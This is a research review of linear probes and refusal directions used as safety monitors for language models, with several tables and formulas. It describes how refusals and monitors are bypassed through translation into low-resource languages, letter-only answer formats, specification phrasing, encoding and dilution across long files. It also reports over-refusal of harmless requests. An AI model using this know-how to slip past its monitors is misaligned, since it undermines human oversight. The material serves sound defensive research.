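In 2024, Anthropic found features for unsafe code and for backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) in one of its models. Later work found that a model trained on insecure code can start to misbehave in chats unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to features for personas, the kinds of character a model can adopt.

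That link suggests that models don't represent code and conversation entirely separately. But insecure code is harmful because of what it does when it runs, so a feature that represents it won't necessarily activate on a quoted insult.

Jiao and Anderson tested a similar distinction in agents that use tools. They compared pairs of transcripts that had the same messages and final action, and differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. One description lacked some information, which made the call unsafe. Guard models' outputs identified the unsafe transcript no better than chance. But a direction in the guards' hidden states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and the figure reached 98% in general-purpose models.

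As a check, they made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called, and the ranking accuracy fell to near chance, so the direction detected more than missing text. A direction fitted to harmful content ranked these pairs less accurately, as expected given that the two directions are nearly perpendicular. By analogy, a monitor for dangerous programs may need a different direction from a monitor for abusive strings, but they didn't test source code.

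*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that tested 13 coding models on requests for information about harmful topics and requests for matching programs. An information request might ask how a keylogger (software that records keystrokes) works, while a code request would ask for one. The models refused nearly all the requests for information, but their refusal rates for code were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower. A working program is usually more dangerous than an explanation, so a model that responded only to the danger would refuse the code requests more often.

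### A refusal direction that works across languages

Translation is a more encouraging case. It changes nearly every word of a request but keeps both its meaning and what the user is asking for. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. The refusal direction for each language was again the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. However, they left out harmful prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse, so this direction mixes harm with refusal.

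Removing the English direction made models far more willing to answer harmful requests in every language. Removing a direction from German, Chinese or Thai also worked, raising compliance in three chat models to around 90% or more in all the languages in which they normally refused. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B cut compliance to zero in most languages.

The exception was Yoruba, a West African language in which the models already seldom refused. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.9% of the harmful Yoruba prompts, compared with 1.9% of the English ones. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B only lowered its compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%.

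These interventions show that the direction controls refusal across languages. They don't show that it detects harm equally well in all of them. Wang and colleagues measured that separately with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group, and $b$ its average distance from the prompts in the other group. The prompt's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

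so a score near 1 means well-separated groups and a score near 0 means overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless prompts had an average score of 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. English also had the highest score in the other two models.

Wang and colleagues see the weaker separation as a main reason that translated harmful requests get past refusals. But in their own results for Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba had a higher score (0.32) than German, yet the model answered 82.9% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

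A later study tested less widely used languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik is a close relative of Persian. The middle column of the table shows how often the model answered harmful English prompts after Ivanova removed the direction fitted to each language:

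| Language | Harmful prompts answered in that language | Harmful English prompts answered without its direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | Nearly all | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 93% | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 33% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 6% | 0.046 |

The Belarusian direction was almost as effective as the English one. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English refusals. It also failed on Bashkir, where removing it lowered compliance from 88% to 72% instead of raising it, as removing a refusal direction should.

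High starting rates can hide such failures. If a model already answers 92% of harmful prompts, a result of 92% after the intervention looks impressive but means that nothing happened. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining room for compliance each intervention used up:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

The Tajik direction had a $\Delta$ of exactly zero on Tajik. Experiments on code would need the same correction, because if a model already writes slurs into most programs, the rate can't rise much.

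Adding the English direction still lowered compliance in the other languages, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can evidently refuse in these languages when something shifts its hidden states in that direction, but harmful prompts in Bashkir and Tajik rarely cause that shift.

Code could have the same problem. If adding the chat refusal direction made a model decline to write an insult into a JSON file, that would show that the direction can still control the model's behaviour, but a monitor needs the insult itself to raise the reading. Ivanova's results also suggest that fitting a new direction may not solve the problem. A refusal direction fitted to code that the model almost never refuses might be as useless as the Bashkir one, although a direct probe for harm could still work.

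### Questions that call for a single letter

Multiple-choice tests keep the language the same but change the kind of answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The team made an open-ended version of each question by removing the options and, where necessary, adjusting the wording, then compared the two versions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

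Both models refused some of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open form as on questions they never refused. The models had the knowledge to answer both groups of questions, and whether they refused depended largely on the format.

#### Following the answer through the layers

To see when each answer took shape, Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens. This method estimates what the model would say next if it had to decide at an earlier layer. A small trained map converts the hidden state at layer $\ell$ into a guess at the final hidden state, and the model's own output step turns that into probabilities:

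$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\big)$$

Here $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the trained map for that layer, $\text{LN}$ is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ converts the result into a score for every token. The team tracked the word "I", the first word of "I can't", as a sign of refusal in Llama. It began 99.5% of Llama's refusals of open questions and 1.7% of its other answers.

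For open questions, the probability of "I" grew gradually from about layer 11, and more so for the questions that Llama usually refused. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of "I" stayed near zero at every layer. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast, with the jump at layers 22 to 25.

#### How far the refusal reading fell

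The team fitted a refusal direction to refused and accepted prompts from a separate collection, then measured each question's cosine similarity to it. At layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction was most distinct, the averages were:

| Prompts | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful comparison prompts | About 0.34 |
| Open questions that Llama usually refused | 0.11–0.12 |
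| The same questions as multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless comparison prompts | About 0.03 |

The open questions scored 0.08 to 0.09 above the harmless prompts and the multiple-choice versions less than 0.01 above them, so about nine-tenths of the difference disappeared. Epifantsev and colleagues describe this as a threefold drop, which measures from zero, but the harmless prompts are a better baseline. Even the open questions scored much lower than the harmful comparison prompts. A monitor with its threshold halfway between the harmful and harmless averages, at about 0.185, would typically have missed both versions.

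The team did not measure harmfulness separately, so the models may have recognised the danger equally well in both formats. The low reading can't show whether they did, because the direction probably reflects some harmfulness as well as refusal. In Llama, the researchers also took the reading just one token after the last instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues had found harmfulness most clearly. Multiple choice could therefore have weakened the refusal signal, the harmfulness signal or both.

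#### What happened when the team switched off attention heads

Epifantsev and colleagues suspected that choosing a letter competes with refusing. They ranked Llama's attention heads by how much each directly raised the scores of A, B, C and D, then switched off the top ten. On questions that Llama usually refused when they were asked without answer choices, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

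This is causal evidence of competition, but only for a small part of the effect. The selected heads are in roughly layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the low refusal reading at layer 11, which must come from something earlier in the model.

The wording of the prompt mattered much more than the heads. When the prompt contained only the question and its four options, Llama's probability of "I" was about 0.5 for questions that it usually refused in open form. Telling it to reply with only a letter cut this to about 0.05, wherever the instruction appeared and in all three wordings tested. Telling it only that this was a multiple-choice question left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. The options themselves were therefore not the main cause of the drop.

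The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker. The letter-only instruction had a similar effect, but the refusal readings were close to zero in both formats, and the comparison used only 67 refused questions. Switching off heads didn't bring refusals back.

The letter-only result matters for code because programmers often ask for only code or valid JSON. Such an instruction also leaves little room for a refusal or warning, and could suppress the refusal signal in the same way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SpecCloak* that five models refused far fewer malicious coding requests when these were phrased as engineering specifications, even with the risk words kept. The models' hidden states also shifted towards those for code output.

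A monitor that reads harmfulness might avoid this problem, but the experiments leave that reading largely unmeasured:

| Form | Harm reading | Refusal reading | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request inside data, including code comments (Wu and Wei) | Decodable with new probes and more examples | Not measured | Not measured |
| Request in another language (Wang and colleagues; Ivanova) | Harmful and harmless prompts less separate than in English | English direction still affects refusal, sometimes only partly | Refusals common in some languages and rare in others |
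| Letter-only multiple choice (Epifantsev and colleagues) | Not measured | Near the harmless level in Llama, unclear in Qwen | Almost no refusals |
| Engineering specification (Chen and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | Far fewer refusals |
| Slur in a string literal (Tan and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Slur usually written without a warning |

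## Whether a probe reads harm or the look of a harmful request

A probe can score well without detecting harm, because it can use any difference between its harmful and harmless training examples, including length, punctuation and a few alarming words. If most of the harmful examples are blunt commands, the probe may learn to recognise blunt commands. It would then miss an insult in a string literal, even if the model's hidden states represented the insult. It might also flag a harmless test fixture because the surrounding code mentions blocking. A change in a probe's score between prose and code therefore means little until researchers know what the probe detected in prose.

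### Probes that fail on new collections

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless ones, using the last token's hidden state. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. The researchers then took harmless training prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested the probes on three collections they had never seen. The ranges below cover seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters:

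| Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on familiar collections | Harmless Dolly prompts passed | Harmful HarmBench prompts caught | Harmful AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

In Wang and colleagues' results, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on the harmful prompts and by 4 to 21 points on the harmless ones. They describe the losses as 15 to 99 points, a range that doesn't show this difference.

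A badly placed threshold could explain part of this, since a probe that calls nearly everything harmless does well on Dolly and badly on the other two. But it can't explain why the ForbiddenQuestions probe for Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts. About a tenth of the Dolly prompts scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so no threshold could separate the two sets correctly.

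Perhaps the probe had learned to detect questions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly or entirely of instructions. Dolly includes ordinary questions, such as how hardwood differs from softwood. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but one of their checks is consistent with such a cue. Probes on the first layer, where little information from the rest of the prompt can have reached the last token, were still 94–98% accurate on familiar data. Final punctuation might be enough to reach that accuracy, as it nearly was for AdvBench and Alpaca in Llorente-Saguer's experiments.

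Naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequencies of words and short phrases, did almost as well as the probes on familiar data. They were 84–100% accurate, and usually above 95%. High accuracy on this kind of test is therefore no evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the sentence pattern, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged most of these rewrites as malicious and labelled only 8–37% correctly. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless rewrites, accuracy rose to 82.7–100%. The team concludes that the probes relied on the phrasing of requests as well as on trigger words, which had caused false alarms on safe prompts.

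The first half of this experiment is convincing, although some of the substitutions made odd sentences. The second half lacks a comparison because the researchers rephrased only harmless prompts. A probe that labels all unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would score 100% on those but would miss rephrased harmful prompts, much as these probes missed most of HarmBench.

Training on a larger mix of data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with the usual random split, but 0.912 when each collection in turn was left out of training and used for testing. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source collection with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the collections were entirely malicious and five were entirely benign, so recognising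 the source was often enough to classify a prompt correctly.

Fomin's examples of such shortcuts include email formatting, which identifies a collection of harmless office emails, and code patterns, which identify particular attack collections. A probe trained on a mixture of such collections might flag a JSON row because of its brackets. However, removing or reweighting the suspected shortcuts didn't close the gap, so they may not be its main cause.

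### Information that a bad probe misses

Wang and colleagues regard shallow pattern-learning as inherent to probing, but their results support this only for probes trained on one harmful and one harmless collection. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time, including on the collections where the probes had failed, so the models could evidently recognise the harm. But the researchers didn't ask about the harmless rewrites, which would have been a harder test, and a direct question may make a model compute something it otherwise wouldn't.

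An experiment on a different property shows how a probe can fail even though better training data would fix it. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes that are supposed to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train them on exam-style questions and ordinary chat, so the format gives the answer away. She also collected the two missing combinations, conversational prompts from a test set and users' requests rewritten as exam questions. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests:

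| Prompt | Probe with the usual training | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test question in exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompt in conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User's request in conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User's request in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe detected format rather than harm. Both probes used the same hidden states from the same model, so the usual probe's failure is not evidence that those states lacked the information. The better result is weaker evidence than it appears, because each of the four rows comes from its own source or rewriting process, and a probe trained on all four could partly have learned to recognise those sources.

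There is evidence that hidden states contain information about harm beyond vocabulary. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained harmfulness probes and a word-count classifier, then applied both unchanged to prompts from an outside source. The probes had AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for the word-count classifier. So a word-count classifier that nearly matches a probe on familiar data may do much worse than the probe on new data.

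Llorente-Saguer also found better transfer than Wang and colleagues. His best directions had an average AUROC of 0.982 on a test that included three datasets not used to fit them. One of these, XSTest, contains safe prompts that look harmful. He trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, which both consist mainly of instructions, and removed the telltale punctuation. He also reported AUROC, whereas Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement, although his main tests used models with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

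### Asking the model to classify the input

If a model can recognise harm when asked, a monitor could ask it. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify it, and took the probe's reading at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the user's reply doesn't change. The researchers tested the method on three models, always on collections that the probe hadn't seen, and compared several instructions of similar length. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, relative to adding nothing:

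| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| A reminder to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify the message as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify the message as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking for the label "malicious" or "benign" raised the AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, even though the instruction never said what they meant. Asking for a classification seems to matter more for ranking than the class names do.

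The label names mattered more when false alarms had to be rare. In Llama, at a false-positive rate of 1%, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised average recall from about 31% to 51%, while asking for "A" or "B" lowered it by 8 points. The researchers treat the sizes of these changes with caution because recall is noisy at such a low false-positive rate.

In Gemma, the added text also made the harmful directions from different collections more similar. Without added text, a direction fitted to all but one source of attacks separated the remaining source from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.74. With added text, the AUROC rose to about 0.93. But any added text had roughly this effect, including the unrelated fact, so the effect can't be specific to classification. In Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already 0.93 and 0.96, respectively, without added text.

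These results are evidence against the claim that probes can't transfer, but they don't rule out that probes depend on surface patterns. David and Fomin argue that their probe can't be relying on trigger words because the A-or-B instruction contains none. But the users' messages still contain trigger words, and a probe could rely on those. The researchers don't claim that their probe detects true harmfulness. They measured how well it ranked prompts, but didn't test it on code or tables or check whether a threshold set on one kind of input worked on another.

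The method could still suit files, since some end in a bracket and others in a word. Adding the same instruction after every input would give a probe on the last token the same token each time.

### Commands and statements

A plain request and a string literal also differ in grammar. In the running example, the request is a command ("Write a message…"), while the literal contains a statement ("You are useless…"). An informal experiment posted on an online forum suggests that this difference can outweigh the difference between harmful and harmless content.

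The experiment used nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters, most of them very small by current standards. Its author fitted a refusal direction to pairs of reply openings, such as "I can't" and "Of course". The test material was 20 sets of four sentences. In one set, two commands asked for a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and two statements described bombs or candles. For each factor, the author calculated partial eta squared,

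$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{error}}},$$

where $SS$ is the sum of squares, a measure of variation. A value near 1 means that the factor's effect is large compared with the leftover variation. Averaged over the models, it was 0.638 for command versus statement and 0.083 for harmful versus harmless.

This doesn't show that the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues tracks grammar instead of danger. Their direction came from whole harmful and harmless requests, measured after the user's text, while the one in this experiment came from fragments of replies. Turning a command into a statement also changes most of the sentence, while replacing "bomb" with "candle" changes one word, whose effect is diluted because the experiment averaged the hidden states of all the tokens. A signal that tracks refusal should also fall when a command becomes a statement,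 because a statement about bombs isn't a request.

The author then used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most, to fit a direction to the differences between paired harmful and harmless commands. This direction separated harmful from harmless text even less well. But the standard method first subtracts the average of the vectors, which here is the difference the pairs have in common, so it may have removed the harm signal before fitting the direction.

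Despite these problems, the experiment gives some reason to think that if the probe's reading is lower in the string literal, the missing command may be a cause.

### One low reading with two explanations

Suppose harmless prose has an average reading of 0, harmful prose has an average of 4, and the monitor's threshold is 2. In code, the harmful text averages 1, so the monitor usually misses it. The signal seems to have faded, but the average for harmless code could be anything:

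| Case | Harmless prose | Harmful prose | Harmless code | Harmful code | Gap in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shifted down | 0 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| The signal weakened | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the probe reads −3 on harmless code, harmful and harmless code are as far apart as harmful and harmless prose, and only the threshold is wrong. Moving it to −1 restores the monitor. If the probe reads 0 on harmless code, the gap is only a quarter as wide as in prose. The readings for harmful text are the same in both cases, so a study that put only harmful text into code couldn't show which case was true.

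In general, let $G$ be the gap between the harmful and harmless averages in one form and $b$ the harmless average. The harmful average is then $b + G$, and its drop from prose to code is

$$(b_{\text{prose}} + G_{\text{prose}}) - (b_{\text{code}} + G_{\text{code}}) = (b_{\text{prose}} - b_{\text{code}}) + (G_{\text{prose}} - G_{\text{code}}).$$

The drop of 3 is entirely a shift in the first case and entirely a loss of signal in the second. A real experiment could easily find a mixture of the two. For example, if harmless code scored −1, the shift would account for 1 point of the drop and the loss of signal for the other 2.

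The gap also has to be compared with the spread of the readings. If both groups follow normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{G}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, a gap of 4 gives an AUROC of 0.998 and a gap of 1 gives 0.76. In the shifted case, the new threshold of −1 would catch about 98% of harmful text and flag 2% of harmless text. In the weakened case, even a threshold halfway between the averages would catch only 69% and flag 31%. But if $\sigma$ also shrank to 0.25 in code, a gap of 1 would separate the groups as well as a gap of 4 did in prose.

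Real monitors can have both faults at once. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. The harmfulness directions were fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca, using a method adapted from Llorente-Saguer, and each threshold was set to catch about 95% of harmful requests. On the main set of 70 pairs, AUROC was 0.701 to 0.860, compared with at least 0.996 on ordinary test collections. The original thresholds still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of 70 in Llama-3.1-8B.

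Schwarz then refitted parts of the monitor on some of the pairs and tested it on others. For the three models in which he also trained new probes, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was:

| Refitted on the pairs | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44–50% |
| The threshold | 23–33% |
| The whole probe | 4–11% |

Moving the old monitor's threshold removed between a third and a half of the error. Much of the rest came from its direction, since new probes could separate the pairs well. The new probes also used a different token position and layer, which may explain some of the improvement. The distinction was therefore readable in the same models where the old monitor gave poor results.

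Those old directions had seemed to generalise well. They wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with the 40–80% that Wang and colleagues reported for their probes. Perhaps they tracked dangerous topics, which would work across lists of harmful requests but fail when a harmless request shared the topic. A moderation fixture poses the same difficulty because it contains abusive content for a legitimate purpose.

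Word-count classifiers trained on the pairs had AUROCs of about 0.95, and adding the new probes' predictions to text-based ones gave no measurable improvement. The pairs therefore still differed in wording despite careful matching, which complicates the new probes' good result. But word-count classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca reached only 0.535 to 0.567 on the pairs, well below the old directions, so those directions captured something beyond vocabulary that transferred to the pairs.

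### When harmless requests look harmful

Leaving out the harmless arm can also hide a failure in the other direction. In a behavioural experiment, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* compared 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then encoded. With encoding, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals rose from 92% to 99% for harmful requests and from 10% to 99% for harmless ones. The first result alone would look like an improvement, but the gap between the two fell from 82 percentage points to 0, so refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

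The encoded prompts differed from the plain ones in two ways. The characters were disguised, and a template announced that the text was encoded. The researchers therefore added an arm with the template around ordinary text. In this separate run, the gap between harmful and harmless refusal rates was:

| Model | Plain text | Template only | Template and encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
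| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

In Llama, the announcement alone caused most of the loss, with the text still undisguised, while in Qwen the disguise caused nearly all of it. If the prompts in a test on code said "Here is a Python file", researchers could wrongly attribute the effect of that announcement to Python syntax.

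A second encoding left Llama with a gap of 0.18, so the complete loss was specific to one combination of model and encoding. Refusal rates also can't rise above 100%, so Llama's hidden states might have separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones even while it refused nearly all of both.

The researchers tested this by fitting a probe to every request in plain text and applying it to encoded versions of the same requests. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models, but they withdrew the result. When a model can decode a prompt, its hidden state for the encoded version is close to the one for the plain version, so the probe could recognise individual requests without detecting harm. After the researchers kept the test requests out of the fitting, the AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811. Those figures were below each model's plain-text baseline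 and may reflect a weakened signal, but the researchers don't claim that the experiment settles the question.

The same mistake is possible with the running example. A probe fitted to "You are useless and nobody wants you on this team" in prose might recognise that sentence in a string literal without detecting harm. All versions of a message, including its harmless twin, should therefore be kept together in either the fitting data or the test data.

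### Controls for a test on code

A test of whether harm remains readable in code needs at least the following controls:

- Harmless twins in every form. These separate a shifted threshold from a weaker signal. Some should reuse the alarming words, such as "The old printer is useless and nobody wants it on this floor", because a probe could separate the original twins just by spotting "useless".
- Wrapper-only arms. One version should keep the coding instructions but leave the message in ordinary prose. Another should keep the code and empty the string, as in `message = ""`. For the fixture, the empty version would show how much of the reading comes from words such as `filter` and `should_block`.
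- Centring by form. Researchers can subtract the average hidden state of harmless text in the same form before taking the reading, $(x - \mu_{\text{form}}) \cdot r$. In the worked example, this moves harmful code back to 4 if everything shifted but leaves it at 1 if the signal weakened. They should estimate the average on separate data and report the uncentred readings too, since an ordinary monitor would use those.
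- Word-count baselines. A word-count classifier should get the same training data and the same test as the probe, including any move from prose to code. If it does equally well, the experiment gives no reason to read hidden states.
- Random directions. A direction should beat many random ones at the same layer. Researchers must not choose each direction's sign after seeing the test results, or even noise will tend to score above 0.5.

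Length is another confound to check. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, character count alone separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.654. In one test by Li and colleagues, the length of Llama's response predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.995. Probes can also fail on long inputs simply because they are long, so the prose and code versions should be similar in length.

Each form needs more than one wrapper. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, put identical task text into 36 combinations of wording that presented it as a test or as ordinary use. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. A direction that contained no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of published scores. Adding wordings made comparisons between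 models more reliable, but adding tasks hardly helped. A study of code would therefore need many file layouts, variable names and instructions, rather than thousands of insults in one template.

As another check, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends removing the part of the hidden states that format features predict and training a probe on the remainder. This works best when every form contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If most of the code examples are harmful, removing the effect of code also removes some of the harm signal.

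Rodríguez and colleagues already used several of these controls in their tool-use experiments, where harm stayed readable across settings. They kept the task text the same, subtracted each setting's average, and compared the shift with random directions. Applying their design to string literals and data files would mainly require new prompts.

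## Monitoring long files and agent sessions token by token

A harmful string can appear anywhere in a file, so a monitor that reads only the last token may miss it even if the hidden states at the string clearly indicate harm. Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI have built monitors that score every token instead. Such a monitor produces thousands of scores for a source file and can produce a million for a long coding session. How it combines them can determine whether it catches a short harmful passage.

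### Ways to combine the scores

Let $s_t$ be the probe's score for token $t$ in a file of $n$ tokens, and suppose the monitor flags the file if the combined score is above 0. In an invented file of 4,000 tokens, a harmful passage of 40 tokens in the middle scores 4 throughout, and every other token scores −0.5. Four simple methods give these results:

| Method | Formula | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
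| Last token | $s_n$ | −0.5 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t$ | −0.46 |
| Highest average over a 40-token window | $\max_t \frac{1}{40}\sum_{k=0}^{39} s_{t-k}$ | 4 |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 4 |

The mean is (40 × 4 − 3,960 × 0.5) / 4,000 = −0.455, because the harmless 99% of the file outweighs the passage. The mean would rise above 0 only if the passage filled more than a ninth of the file.

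Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but every token then becomes a chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token has a probability $p$ of scoring above 0, and tokens are independent, the chance that a harmless file sets off the monitor is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 33% for a 4,000-token file and practically 100% for a million tokens. Keeping that chance to 1% for the 4,000-token file would require a $p$ of about one in 400,000. Real tokens aren't independent, because neighbouring hidden states share most of their context, so false alarms tend to cluster and fewer files contain one than the formula predicts.

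Averaging scores over a sliding window reduces false alarms from single tokens, but it also dilutes the signal from passages shorter than the window. One stray token scoring 4 raises a 40-token average only to −0.39, so it causes no alarm. The window length still has to suit the passage, though. The insult in the running example is only about 11 tokens long. If each of those tokens scored 4, the highest average would be 2.6 with a 16-token window and 0.7 with a 40-token one.

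An exponential moving average does a similar job and has to store only one number:

$$e_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}.$$

The monitor then uses the highest value of $e_t$. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, five harmful tokens raise the average from −0.5 to 3.9. But a single stray token raises it to 1.75, so this setting is nearly as prone to false alarms as the maximum.

Attention weighting lets the probe learn which tokens matter. If $y_t$ is the hidden state after a small network has processed it, and $q$ and $v$ are learned vectors, the combined score is

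$$\frac{\sum_t e^{\,q\cdot y_t}\,(v\cdot y_t)}{\sum_t e^{\,q\cdot y_t}}.$$

Here $v \cdot y_t$ is the token's score and $e^{\,q\cdot y_t}$ is its weight. If the probe gives each harmful token 50 times the weight of a harmless one, the invented file scores 1.0 and the monitor flags it. If the same passage is in a file of a million tokens, the score falls to −0.49, because attention weighting reduces dilution but doesn't prevent it in a long enough file.

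A recurrent probe keeps a small memory that it updates at every token. In a minGRU, a simple network of this type, the memory $m_t$ follows

$$m_t = (1-g_t)\odot m_{t-1} + g_t\odot c_t,$$

where the probe computes both the new content $c_t$ and the gate $g_t$ from the current token, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Each entry of the gate is between 0 and 1. A moving average always replaces the same fraction of its old value, whereas a recurrent probe learns when to keep its memory and when to overwrite it. It could, for example, retain a suspicious request while the model works through several tool calls.

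### Short training and long prompts at Google

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared most of these methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read one middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained nearly all the probes on short prompts and conversations, and set the thresholds on short prompts only.

For the long tests, they combined harmful requests with whole repositories of harmless code. The request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. They built the harmless long prompts similarly from ordinary coding requests, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows how the probes and Gemini itself performed:

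| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| The same type of probe, switched to maxima for testing | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention within a 10-token window, then the maximum | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
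| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes worked on short attacks but missed most of the long ones, as expected from dilution. At one point Kramár and colleagues attribute the attention probe's errors to false alarms on long inputs, but in their results it raised no false alarms and missed many attacks. Switching to maxima let the probe catch every long attack, but it then flagged 44% of the harmless prompts.

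The windowed design, which the researchers selected for further tests, largely fixed both problems. It computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so the signal from a harmful token can be diluted only by the other nine tokens in its window. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the hidden states of million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

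Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. They kept two designs, both of which relied on maxima. The later one missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the harmless long prompts.

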